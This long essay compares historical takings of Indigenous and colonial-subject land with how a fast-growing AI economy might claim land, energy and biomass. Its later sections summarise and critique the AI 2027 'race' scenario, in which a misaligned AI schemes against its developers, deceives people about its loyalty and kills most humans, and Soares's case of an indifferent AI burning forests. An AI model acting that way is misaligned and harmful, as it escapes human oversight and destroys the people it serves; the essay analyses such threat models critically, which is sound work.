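Low land value might protect a reservation from allotment, but it did not prevent Indigenous nations from losing much larger territories through cession. Federal agencies manage more than 640 million acres, nearly 30 percent of the land in the United States, and settlers at first considered much of it nearly worthless. One possible reason Indigenous nations lost this land anyway is that a single treaty could cover good and bad land together, so the government acquired the mountains at little additional expense.

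The land that remained was often poor. Gregg and Cooper cite congressional hearings in 1934 in which roughly 40 percent of the remaining Indian land was described as desert or semi-desert, "nearly or quite worthless". Some of it had already been desert when the government created the reservations. The *Choices* article reports that only about a quarter of reservation land today is prime farmland or farmland of unique or statewide importance.

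### Other explanations for the pattern

Land value predicts the order of allotment fairly well, but settlers' demand for land may not be the reason. The policy's official aim was assimilation, and reformers who wanted Native Americans to become farmers also had reason to begin with the best farmland.

Carlson's finding about population growth does not rule out the defensive case for allotment, because reformers like Bishop Hare, who saw allotment as a defence against settlers, would also have acted sooner where settlement was growing. But settlers' demand for land is what made these reformers hurry, so opportunity cost remains an important cause even if the reformers' own motives were defensive.

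High farm prices and the lack of Native demand for allotment are harder to explain through assimilation. According to the research profile *Leonard A. Carlson*, the government often chose reservations for allotment when it suited surrounding white farmers, not when Native Americans wanted it. The profile also notes that Native farming declined after allotment. Sutton counts this as support for the demand model, but it is weaker evidence of motive, because sincere reformers could have designed a bad policy.

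Sutton describes another pattern in Carlson's work, in which the order of allotment corresponded well to tribes' previous experience of markets, and therefore to their readiness to accept private property. Officials might have started with the nations they thought would adapt most easily. But a nation that had traded with settlers for decades probably also lived near them, on land with access to a market, so market experience and land value would predict the same order.

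A good test would compare experienced nations on poor land with inexperienced nations on good land. The Cherokee are a partial test. Gregg and Cooper note that Cherokee individuals had long held private rights to their buildings, fences and crops, though the nation owned the land. One estimate found that before their removal from the Southeast in the 1830s, the Cherokee were as self-sufficient in farming as their white neighbours. If experience had determined the order of allotment, Congress should have chosen them among the first. Instead, it exempted them at first because they opposed allotment, then pressed them into it in the 1890s. This is only one case, but it shows that experience didn't guarantee early allotment.

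The economist Fred McChesney argued in 1990 that the Office of Indian Affairs benefited from allotment because it brought the office more work and therefore a larger budget. He argued that the office supported ending the policy in 1934 once further allotment threatened to shrink its responsibilities. Gregg and Cooper tested his argument with more detailed spending records from 1877 to 1945 and found no evidence for it. They point out that the total budget is a misleading measure because it also included schools, court judgments and New Deal relief.

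The events of 1934 also fit McChesney's account badly. Commissioner John Collier's original bill would have returned allotted land to tribal ownership and reduced the Office's role in managing it. Senator Burton Wheeler, the bill's co-sponsor, was among those who insisted on keeping federal control. Even if a desire for larger budgets helps explain why the government adopted allotment, land value could still have determined which reservations it allotted first.

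Allen and Leonard argue that late homesteads protected the government against lawsuits, which is a stronger challenge to a simple account based on land value. Land worth less than the usual $1.25 an acre attracted only homesteaders, who did not have to pay that price, and the risk of a lawsuit lowered its value further. The government could have waited for prices to rise and then sold the land, but it let homesteaders have it.

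On this theory, the land where settlers were most needed did not have to be the best farmland. This is consistent with the evidence that good land went first, because a reservation's value could affect when the government opened it, while the risk of a lawsuit affected how it disposed of the land afterwards. But the theory means that land did not need to be very valuable for someone to take it.

Of these explanations for which reservations the government allotted first, settlers' demand has the best support. The data cannot show how many officials sincerely believed in assimilation, and they leave the role of prior market experience uncertain.

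### Why poor land sometimes went with higher incomes

Leonard and colleagues also found a U-shaped relationship between prime farmland and the incomes of Native Americans on reservations from 1970 to 2010. Incomes were higher on reservations with little prime land or a great deal of it than on those in between. Across US counties, by contrast, those with more prime farmland had higher incomes.

They attribute the low incomes on reservations with middling land to fractionation, the division of a parcel's ownership among more and more heirs. Whether a parcel fractionated depended on when the government allotted it. The 25-year trust period on a parcel allotted in 1890 ended in 1915, and the owner could then sell the land or leave it to one child. The trust on a parcel allotted in 1915 was due to end in 1940, but in 1934 Congress extended it indefinitely. Reservations with middling land were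 more likely to have parcels still in trust in 1934.

If the owner of 160 acres has four heirs, and each heir in turn has four, 64 people own the parcel after three generations. If it rents for $1,600 a year, each receives $25, so it is hardly worth anyone's time to negotiate a better use for it. According to the Hoover Institution essay, trust parcels can have hundreds of owners, who must agree on how to use the land. They cannot use it as collateral for a loan, and they need approval from the Bureau of Indian Affairs to lease it. By 1933, about 17.8 million acres were in individual trust, compared with 29.5 million in tribal trust and 22.3 million in fee simple.

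Reservations with the poorest land mostly avoided this problem because the government never divided them. A tribe that still held its land in common could decide how to use it without tracing each parcel's heirs, though it too needed federal approval for many decisions. On reservations with the best land, at the other end of the U, owners usually had full title, and many had sold to outsiders.

The Hoover essay, which favours private title, cites evidence that seems to point the other way. On 39 western reservations, individual trust land was 30 to 40 percent less productive for farming than fee simple land, and tribal trust land was 80 to 90 percent less productive. But the government tended to allot the better land, so tribal land may have been worse to begin with. The Burke Act had also let officials give full title early to people they considered competent, so the owners differed too.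 Some of the gap may reflect which land and which people left the trust system. Tribes can also earn income from sources other than farming.

Once Leonard and colleagues accounted for fractionation, better land went with higher incomes on reservations too. Poor land raised incomes only by making a reservation less likely to go through a damaging form of allotment. The high incomes at the other end of the U should also be treated with caution, because an average for a reservation's Native residents leaves out the families who sold their land and moved away.

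## Resources discovered later, and protections that held

Poor soil kept some reservations out of allotment, but it deterred only people who wanted farms. A desert can hold copper, and a river valley can be the best place for a reservoir. Either discovery would raise the opportunity cost of leaving the land alone, as finding gold did in the earlier example of the grazing valley.

The gain from taking a piece of land (*g*) depends on its most profitable known use. Prospectors and inventors keep finding new uses. Although prices fall and some uses become obsolete, the people of the enclave can lose their land if even one use makes taking it profitable in any year.

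Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone finds a use valuable enough to make *g* exceed *c* + *p*. The enclave's chance of keeping the land is then 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent, over one century and about 13 percent over two. The 1 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that the expense and the penalty stay the same and that nobody returns lost land. Neither assumption always holds, but the calculation shows how a small yearly risk can add up to a probable loss.

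Officials could not remove this risk by keeping gold and silver out of the reservations, because they could only avoid deposits they knew about.

### The Black Hills

The Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 made the Black Hills part of the Great Sioux Reservation and promised the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". An army expedition under George Custer found gold there in 1874. The government tried to buy the hills, but the Sioux refused. In late 1875 President Ulysses Grant stopped using the army to keep miners out, and war followed in 1876. Congress then cut off the Sioux's food rations until they gave up the land.

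According to Scherer's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (2004), only about 10 percent of the adult men signed the new agreement, under military duress, although the treaty required three-quarters. Congress enacted it anyway in 1877, taking about 7 million acres. The guarantee had lasted nine years, three of them after gold was discovered.

The Sioux sued in 1920. The Court of Claims dismissed their case in 1942, and a second attempt, through the Indian Claims Commission, failed because of the earlier dismissal. In 1978 Congress passed an act that let them bring the claim again. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, that the 1877 act had taken property and that the government owed compensation. The award was $17.1 million plus interest from 1877, about $102 million in all.

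This was a legal victory, but it would have done little to deter anyone in 1877. The principal comes to roughly $2.44 an acre. The Homestake mine in the Black Hills alone produced about 40 million ounces of gold before it closed in 2002, worth more than $800 million even at the official price of 1877, although that is revenue rather than profit and most of it came much later. Taxpayers also paid the penalty a century later, rather than the miners or the Congress that had opened the land to them.

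The Sioux have never accepted the money, because they regard the hills as stolen and think taking payment would amount to selling them. "They wanted the Black Hills," a former federal trustee told PBS (2011). *Black Hills still not for sale* (Nauman) reports speculation that the untouched fund has earned more than $1 billion in interest.

### Kakamega

Kenya's colonial government made a similar promise to its African subjects, with a longer list of safeguards. A bill printed in the Kenya Gazette (1928) would have set aside native reserves for the use of the colony's tribes "for ever". The Native Lands Trust Ordinance followed in 1930. The governor could still remove land from a reserve for mining, but officials had to bring the plan before the local native council, and the governor had to replace the land with an equal area of Crown land, as close as possible in value.

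Prospectors found gold in 1931 near Kakamega, in the North Kavirondo reserve, where the Luyia people lived. Sir Robert Hamilton, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, confirmed the location to the House of Commons in February 1932, according to Hansard (1932), the record of British parliamentary debates. By December he had left the government and was asking ministers why Kenya was changing the law.

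The amendment let the governor temporarily exclude land from the reserve for mining leases and compensate for it with money instead of other land. Officials no longer had to notify the native council, although a local board with African representatives would consider each case. When William Lunn, a Labour member, said that Africans regarded the two-year-old ordinance as their Magna Carta, the Colonial Secretary, Philip Cunliffe-Lister, replied that he could not hold up a valuable development "on a technical point". He also told the House that the gold already belonged to the Crown (Hansard, 1932), which meant that the reserve had only ever protected the surface.

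The government's supporters had some reasonable arguments. A lease would last 5 to 21 years, after which the land would return to the reserve. Replacing every leased acre with another, perhaps 20 miles away, would have left the reserve looking like a chessboard. They also stressed how little land was involved. In a debate reported in Hansard (1933), one member put the area at 1.5 square miles out of a reserve of 2,300, less than a tenth of one percent, and said that nobody had yet been evicted.

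That estimate came before the government issued any leases, so it was a poor guide to the eventual effect. These members of Parliament also reversed the small-fraction argument, since they thought taking the land was acceptable if the enclave would lose so little. They measured the loss against the whole reserve, though the households living above the gold could lose everything they farmed.

In *A failed Eldorado*, Shilaro (2000) concludes that the colonial authorities flagrantly violated Luyia land rights for economic reasons. Households gave up land for little cash, and legal restrictions kept Africans from mining gold for themselves. By 1952 the goldfield had largely disappointed its backers, but Luyia distrust of the government's farm policies outlasted colonial rule.

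A mining company has confirmed that 1.27 million ounces of gold remain at one site in Kakamega, according to The Star's *Joho, Barasa in talks over Kakamega gold mine* (2025). The company would need about 337 acres, mostly private land, affecting some 800 households. Four people had died in clashes between police and gold-mining workers. Residents now have an elected county assembly, which scheduled a hearing on two petitions against the project for April 2026 (Imenza, 2026, *Kakamega assembly to hear petitions challenging Ikolomani gold mining plan*).

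### The Garrison Dam

At Fort Berthold, in North Dakota, outsiders wanted a long stretch of low ground along the Missouri River because engineers could use its shape to form a reservoir and control floods downstream. The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, known together as the Three Affiliated Tribes, lived on this land. An 1851 treaty had recognised 12.5 million acres as theirs, but by 1949 the reservation was down to about 585,000.

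Congress authorised a system of dams on the Missouri in 1944, and the Army Corps of Engineers started work on the Garrison Dam in April 1946, before the tribes had agreed to anything. Congress offered them $5.1 million in 1947. They signed a contract the next year because, as the Secretary of the Interior's office later admitted to Congress, they felt "helpless to do otherwise". An act of October 1949 transferred the land and raised the payment to $12.6 million, though the tribes had valued the land at almost $22 million. *Compensation Claims Analyses Overstate Economic Losses* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, suggests that the tribes settled partly because construction was already under way and partly because they feared that holding out would bring them less.

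The government took 152,360 acres, about a quarter of what remained. The US House of Representatives' *Providing for the Ratification by Congress of a Contract* (1949) describes the flooded land as the best on the reservation, with its only timber, most accessible groundwater and the sheltered pasture that kept cattle alive in winter. The tribes owned more than 7,000 cattle and were, in the committee's view, close to economic independence. About 80 percent of their members had to move, according to *N.D. tribe asks Congress to fulfill 50-year-old promise* (2003), and the water cut the remaining land into five pieces.

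The engineers could have been more flexible. Prairie Public's *Bottomlands Relocation* (2021) notes that the Corps changed the project's specifications to protect Williston, a mostly white town upstream, but did nothing similar for the tribes. Fort Berthold was one of seven reservations where the Missouri dams permanently flooded more than 350,000 acres in total, according to GAO.

Later governments returned some of what the tribes had lost. Congress restored mineral rights under much of the taken land in 1984 and created a $149.2 million compensation fund in 1992. In December 2016, federal agencies gave back 25,000 acres (Thomas, 2021). But the minerals under the old riverbed, in what is now oil country, are still in dispute. The Interior Department under President Biden concluded that the tribes owned them, and its solicitor has since decided in favour of North Dakota, according to E&E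 News' *Interior reasserts North Dakota’s claim to invaluable riverbed*.

### Oak Flat

A similar conflict is under way in Arizona over Oak Flat, a site about 60 miles east of Phoenix that is sacred to the San Carlos Apache and other tribes. It was never part of a modern reservation, so the Apache had no title to defend. It was part of the Tonto National Forest, and President Dwight Eisenhower closed it to mining in 1955. Geologists later found one of the world's largest undeveloped copper deposits underneath. The ore is about 1.5 percent copper, which is rich by industry standards.

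In 2014 Congress put a clause in its annual defence bill requiring the Forest Service to trade the land to Resolution Copper, a joint venture of the mining companies Rio Tinto and BHP. The exchange gave the company 2,422 acres, according to Agri-Pulse's *Forest Service completes land exchange for copper mine*. The government received about 5,000 acres elsewhere, and the appraisal left out the value of the copper, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The company plans to mine the ore from below, and the ground above will collapse into a crater.

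Apache Stronghold, a group of tribal members and supporters, argued that destroying the site would violate their religious freedom. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, calling the refusal a "grievous mistake". In a separate case, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals refused on March 13, 2026 to block the exchange. The judges acknowledged grave harm to Apache religious practice but wrote that "Congress has chosen to transfer this land" (quoted in a later update to Eos' *Supreme Court Rejects Tribal Appeal to Halt Planned Copper Mine*, 2025).

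Title passed within days. USDA (2026), whose Forest Service carried out the exchange, expects the mine to bring the federal government $200 million a year. The Supreme Court rejected an emergency appeal on March 19, and on September 29 the Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider, with five judges dissenting. A lawsuit over the environmental review continues in district court, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer* (2026). The opponents can still win, but they would now have to undo a completed transfer. Rio Tinto evidently doesn't expect them to succeed, since it approved another $144 million for the project in November, according to Jamasmie's *Rio Tinto injects $144M into Resolution Copper after Arizona land battle win* (2026).

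### Land that came back or stayed protected

If a valuable resource always led to a taking, none of the following cases should exist.

Blue Lake, in the mountains of northern New Mexico, is the most important religious site of Taos Pueblo. President Theodore Roosevelt put it and the surrounding forest under federal control in 1906, and the Pueblo campaigned for 64 years to recover the land. In 1965 the Indian Claims Commission found that the government had taken it unjustly. The Pueblo, like the Sioux, wanted the land rather than money. The forest had timber, and its streams supplied farmers downstream. Clinton Anderson, an influential senator from New Mexico, opposed the return, but President Richard Nixon supported it and the Senate approved it 70 to 12. In December 1970 Nixon signed a law placing 48,000 acres in trust for the Pueblo.

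Congress gave up less by returning Blue Lake than it would by returning the Black Hills, which contain towns, ranches and Mount Rushmore. The federal government already owned the forest around Blue Lake, and no towns stood on it. Congress lost some timber and set a precedent it would have preferred to avoid.

*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) concerned much more valuable land. Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, argued that Oklahoma could not prosecute him because his crimes took place on the Creek reservation. The state replied that the reservation had ceased to exist around the time of statehood. The Supreme Court sided with McGirt, five to four. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that allotment had moved parcels into private hands, but Congress had never ended the reservation, and a court could not do so in its place. The reservation's boundary encloses about 3 million acres,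 including most of Tulsa.

The decision restored jurisdiction but not property, so no homeowner in Tulsa lost a house, which made it much easier for the state to accept. Congress also kept the power that the Court had recognised in *Lone Wolf*, and could still abolish the reservation if it did so clearly. In 2022, after Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Court narrowed the effect of *McGirt* by letting the state prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations.

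In Brazil, the Yanomami kept land that contained gold. As many as 40,000 miners entered their part of the Amazon in the late 1980s, bringing malaria and violence. The government at first proposed to protect only 19 separate patches, less than a third of the territory. The Yanomami leader Davi Kopenawa and supporters in Brazil and abroad campaigned for years. In May 1992, shortly before Brazil hosted the Earth Summit, President Fernando Collor approved a single territory of about 9.6 million hectares, slightly larger than Portugal.

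Almost all of that forest is still standing. Hutukara, the Yanomami's own association, found that illegal mining had cleared about 5,050 hectares by the end of 2022, or 0.05 percent of the territory. This is partly because the area is remote, with few roads for bringing in cattle or taking out timber. The Yanomami were in serious danger even though so little forest had been cleared. Mining had quadrupled in four years under a government that sympathised with the miners, and it polluted rivers with mercury and spread malaria. A new government declared a public health emergency in January 2023 and sent in forces to remove the miners, after which the clearing slowed sharply.

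On December 1, 2026, a federal court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 decision to block the Pebble mine, at a very large deposit near Bristol Bay, Alaska, though the case does not involve a reservation. According to Trustees for Alaska's *Court upholds hard-won victory against Pebble mine* (2026), the state and the mining company had challenged the decision, and several tribes and conservation groups helped defend it. Trustees for Alaska represented some of those groups, so its account is not neutral, but the ruling is clear enough.

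### What the protections depended on

These successes are too few and too well known to show how often protection works. They are more useful for identifying the obstacles to a taking.

The courts deferred to Congress's clear decision on Oak Flat. In *McGirt*, they held the state to a promise because Congress had never cancelled it. Such a promise can be decisive, since cancelling it takes time, votes and some public embarrassment, but the protection may be temporary. In Idaho, courts have blocked a land swap with the Simplot company, which wants more room to store phosphate waste, citing the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes' treaty rights there. Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho’s Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026) reports that the swap is now in a military budget bill, as the Oak Flat exchange was in 2014.

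Courts also can't help people who have no way to get a case heard. The Sioux needed an act of Congress in 1978 before a court would reconsider their claim. McGirt could raise the reservation question because criminal defendants have a right to appeal. Both depended on a stronger society that had agreed to be bound by its own judges. They also had a modest kind of power, because they had the standing and the lawyers to hold that society to its agreement.

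Votes are a more obvious form of power. The Luyia had none in the Parliament that debated their land, and the 2,215 people of Fort Berthold were a tiny minority in North Dakota. But voting power doesn't explain why Taos Pueblo won Blue Lake, since it had far too few voters to move the Senate and a senator from its own state opposed it.

Taos Pueblo had allies instead, but allies have not always succeeded. Bodleian Libraries' *Kakamega Gold Field, 1928-1942* catalogues a file in which Lord Lugard, the best-known colonial administrator of his day, wrote to missionaries and the Archbishop of Canterbury about the threat to African rights. Kenya amended the law anyway. Their concern was probably sincere, but the government faced few consequences for ignoring it.

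Commercial fishermen who depend on Bristol Bay's salmon opposed the Pebble mine because it would have harmed them too. Allies defending their own income can protect an enclave even if its people have no power, but they can't be expected to help where that income isn't at risk. If the copper had been in a valley without salmon, the fishermen would have had no financial reason to oppose the mine.

A change in public values requires the least from the enclave's people, since outsiders might in principle change their minds without prompting. By 1970 many Americans were ashamed of how their government had treated Native Americans, and Nixon could return a sacred lake to the Pueblo without losing much political support. But the Pueblo had spent decades explaining to outsiders why the lake mattered, and Kopenawa did the same for the Yanomami. Both could speak to people who had power and were willing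 to listen.

Protection that rests on other people's values also has to be renewed. The legal boundary of the Yanomami territory was the same in 2018, when mining was beginning to surge, as in 2023, when the government sent forces to stop it. By then, Brazil's leaders were willing to do more to enforce the boundary.

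## What an expanding AI economy would want from Earth

Settlers and mining companies wanted land with particular things, such as good soil, gold or a valley that could be dammed for a reservoir. They had little reason to take a reservation that had none of these. An economy of robots, factories and computers could use almost any place, because it could run on sunlight. How soon it reached a particular place would depend mostly on how fast it grew.

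### Why it would start on Earth

At the beginning, a superintelligence would need factories, mines, ports and power lines, all of which are on Earth. It would also have reason to expand into space, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and the other planets contain far more metal than robots could ever mine here.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, describes how the expansion might begin. AI systems convert existing factories to make robots, much as countries converted car plants to build tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. The robots help build better factories, which make better robots. At first the robot economy can buy materials and energy from people, which lets it grow faster than it could alone. It needs its own mines and power plants only once it is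 about as large as the human economy. An expansion that began on an asteroid would have no factories to convert and no one to buy materials or energy from.

Launching things is also expensive, though it might not stay so. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 17 kilowatt-hours of energy, which costs less than $2 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. But rocket companies charge thousands of dollars per kilogram even for a low orbit. Most of the difference pays for hardware, labour and inefficient engines, so an automated economy could probably reduce it a lot.

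The cost of launch explains why an AI economy would begin on Earth, but not why it would stay. Moving into space would increase its demands on Earth for a while, because robots would have to mine the metal and build the rockets here.

### Land, minerals, energy and cooling

People have built on very little of Earth's land. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put urban and built-up land at about 1.5 million square kilometres, out of roughly 100 million that are habitable. They concluded that a shortage of land or energy probably wouldn't stop AI from making the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, because there was so much room left.

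The same figures are less comforting for people living on the land the economy could expand into. If built-up land doubled every year, it would cover all the habitable land in just over six years, so a limit too distant to slow the economy down could still be only a few years away.

Solar farms are a simple example. Suppose they cover 1 percent of the land and double in area each year:

| Years from the start | Share of land covered |
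| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 6 | 64% |
| about 6.6 | 100% |

After three years, 92 percent of the land is still free, and a person living on it might reasonably feel safe. After six years, more than a third is still free, but it is all taken in less than eight months. A real economy would slow down as it ran into mountains, ice and shortages of equipment, so taking the remaining land would take longer. The example still shows why people would have little warning if they judged their safety by how much land was unused.

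Such an economy would also rank land differently than settlers did. Some reservations escaped allotment partly because they were too dry to farm. But deserts are among the best places for solar panels, since they have few clouds and no trees to clear. An enclave on land that humans consider nearly worthless might be one of the first places a solar-powered economy used.

Minerals may matter less to an AI economy than they have to human miners. *The industrial explosion*, the analysis behind the estimate that robot factories could reproduce themselves in about a year, predicts that energy will limit the number of robots before raw materials do. Human industry has usually got around shortages by using materials more efficiently, finding substitutes or mining poorer ores. The human body also shows that a capable machine can consist mostly of carbon, oxygen and other common elements.

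Substitutes would make any one deposit less valuable to an AI economy. A mining company wants Oak Flat because the ore there has roughly 250 times the average copper concentration of Earth's crust. Machines made of silicon, aluminium and carbon would not need that copper. But those elements are common nearly everywhere, so people could no longer count on their land having nothing worth mining.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that human energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. Other common figures imply a factor of nearly 9,000, since humanity uses about 20 terawatts and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the lower limit in ten years and the higher one in thirteen, so even a large error in the estimated limit would change the date by only a few years.

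Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which must be removed. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a rack of servers in an AI data centre can give off as much heat as 30 household gas boilers. The power packed into AI servers increased elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. Rivers, coasts and cold regions would therefore be valuable to an AI economy as places to get rid of heat. At a large enough scale, the heat would warm the whole planet, including places where nobody had built anything.

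### How quickly the robots could multiply

The human economy doubles about every twenty years, and the fastest-growing countries have doubled theirs in less than ten. A doubling time of one year would be much faster than anything economists have observed.

*The industrial explosion* estimates in two ways how long it would take to double the stock of factories and machines. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about half the value of their buildings, machines and equipment. If all of that output had been new factories and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Superhuman managers might get two to four times as much out of the same equipment, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

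Factories today do nothing like this, because they need workers and most of their output goes to consumers. The calculation assumes that AI has removed the need for workers and that whoever is in charge prefers growth to consumer goods such as cars or refrigerators.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot that worked as well as a good manual worker would take to earn the cost of building another. A simple calculation gives about five months. Allowing for obstacles it ignores raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in designing and managing robots could then halve that.

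The two methods give similar answers, but they are less independent than they look because both take today's physical technology and add an unlimited supply of excellent AI direction. Both would be too optimistic if good direction matters less on a factory floor than assumed. At one point, the analysis gives a range of "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

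Growth could also accelerate, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Judging by other industries, the time it takes the number of robots to double might halve after one to five doublings. Physics and engineering would limit how fast the number could grow, and animals give some idea of that limit. A rat population can double in about six weeks in good conditions, and fruit flies can do it in days. *AI 2027* raises the possibility of artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the oceans within two months.

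Acceleration makes a large difference. *The industrial explosion* estimates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much energy as a human body. Companies have built fewer than 100,000. Reaching 100 trillion would take about 30 doublings.

| Assumption about doubling time | Time for 30 doublings |
| --- | --- |
| Six years, as at present | 180 years |
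| One year throughout | 30 years |
| Starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, but never falls below six weeks | just under 7 years |
| The same, with no lower limit | about 5 years |

The last row is physically doubtful, since its final doublings would take less than a day. The third row is more cautious, but it assumes that everything robots depend on improves as quickly as the robots do. If chip factories or transformers still took a year to double, they would soon limit how fast the number of robots could grow. An expansion over one or two decades is easier to defend than one over five years. With a doubling time of six years, the outcome would depend mostly on what happened in the next century.

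### Living things as fuel

Soares points out that an AI economy might also burn plants and animals for their energy. By a rough figure that Soares gave from memory, burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day.

Burning all the plants on an average piece of land would release about as much energy as the land receives from the sun in seven days. A common estimate is that the world's plants contain 450 billion tonnes of carbon, which implies about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter. At 18 megajoules per kilogram, that is about 110 megajoules for each square metre of land, and an average square metre receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight a day. If a power station turned 35 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity and solar panels converted 20 percent of the sunlight, the plants would provide as much electricity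 as panels covering the same land would in about twelve days. A dense forest holds much more energy than this average, and a desert holds almost none.

Whether the fuel is worth having depends on the size of the economy. The world's plants contain enough energy to supply humanity for about 25 years, which might be attractive to an AI economy no larger than ours. Earth receives the same amount of energy from the Sun in about a day. An economy that had already covered much of Earth in solar panels would gain very little by burning the last forests.

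Soares replies that an indifferent AI could both collect the sunlight and burn the forests, as long as the wood gave more energy than it took to harvest. This follows if the AI places no value on the forests and nobody would penalise it for burning them, since even a small net gain in energy would then be reason enough to do so.

The land under the plants would probably be worth more to an AI than the plants themselves. Within two weeks, solar panels on that land could generate as much energy as the vegetation contains, and they could then keep working for decades. An AI might therefore clear a forest to make room for panels and burn the wood as a by-product. Human bodies would add almost nothing to the total energy. But people eat plants, or animals that eat plants, and would starve if an AI used either the vegetation or the land for something else.

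### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes how this kind of expansion might look to the people in its way. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American company keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect of working against them, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

By 2028 the AI's successor is managing special economic zones, where the government has waived most regulations to speed up factory construction. It directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. China has similar zones under its own misaligned AI. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a treaty that replaces both with a single successor. People believe the new AI is loyal to humanity, but it serves a compromise between its predecessors' goals.

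The zones become crowded, so governments create more of them around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI then gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and for about three months it builds around them, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans impede it too much and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. The AI's economy spreads through the solar system only after the killings.

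This story is not evidence that AI systems would behave this way. Its writers had to choose many details that they considered individually unlikely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that they had given the particular goals they wrote for the AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The scenario is useful mainly because it puts the steps in order, so a reader can ask which of them depend on the others.

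Rapid growth in a limited area leads fairly directly to the zones filling up. Killing people is a separate step, since an AI that found them inconvenient could also move them, or leave them where they were and build more slowly. Lifland now puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 percent. Many of the authors put it close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. Lifland thinks that keeping people alive would slow the industrial build-up only a little, and that the AI could move them all to Antarctica.

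That suggestion resembles what the US government did when it moved eastern nations to land it had little use for at the time, and it would have a similar weakness. Antarctica would be a refuge only as long as the AI was willing to leave it unused. Cold places are useful for cooling computers, and in the authors' own scenario the AI covers the icecaps with factories and panels.

The AI's long wait in the scenario is also hard to reconcile with its later decision to kill people. It has effectively won by the end of 2027, but it kills no one until 2030 because it wants to be certain that its factories can run without human help. Lifland explained that the AI sacrifices very little by waiting, compared with the resources it could eventually control. If it can accept a delay of more than two years, it isn't obvious why it should find building around people intolerable after three months. Perhaps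 waiting served the AI's own security and sparing people would not, but then its motives matter more than its need for space.

The forecasters have also changed their estimates of when all this might start. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything, although their median dates were later. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and a colleague estimated that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, based on measures such as revenue and how much AI speeds up programming. None of this tests the race ending, because the scenario's robot zones do not open until 2028.

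Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since published a different kind of scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but does not predict that governments will follow it.

### Data centres in late 2026

AI already competes with other users for electricity, though on a much smaller scale. The IEA reports that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects this to roughly double to about 950 in 2030, or roughly 3 percent of global demand. Consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50 percent in 2025. At that rate it would double in less than two years, but the IEA expects shortages of chips, gas turbines and grid connections to slow that growth.

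The local effects are larger than the global ones. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030. Worldwide, industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main sources of growth in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). In November 2026 the IEA warned in its annual outlook that investment in data centres was pushing power grids towards their limits, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

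Data centres use very little land. If solar farms supplied all the electricity that the IEA expects data centres to need in 2030, at a typical 10 watts per square metre averaged over the year, the farms would cover about 11,000 square kilometres. That is roughly the size of Jamaica and about 0.01% of the world's habitable land. But that area would have to double only a little more than 13 times to cover all habitable land.

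Some residents have resisted even this modest expansion. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of a large proposed data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer kept pursuing the project, but the vote forced it to propose an air-cooled design that would not need the city's water.

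Companies are also exploring putting computers in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and nobody lives nearby. Google announced a research project called Suncatcher in November 2025 and planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Google's researchers estimated that computing in orbit might not compete on cost with computing on the ground until launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, perhaps in the mid-2030s.

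If data centres moved to orbit, they would compete less with people for land. They would still make other demands on Earth, because the chips, panels and rockets would come from factories and mines on the ground. An AI that could build cheaply in orbit might also eventually build enough to block some of the sunlight that people need.

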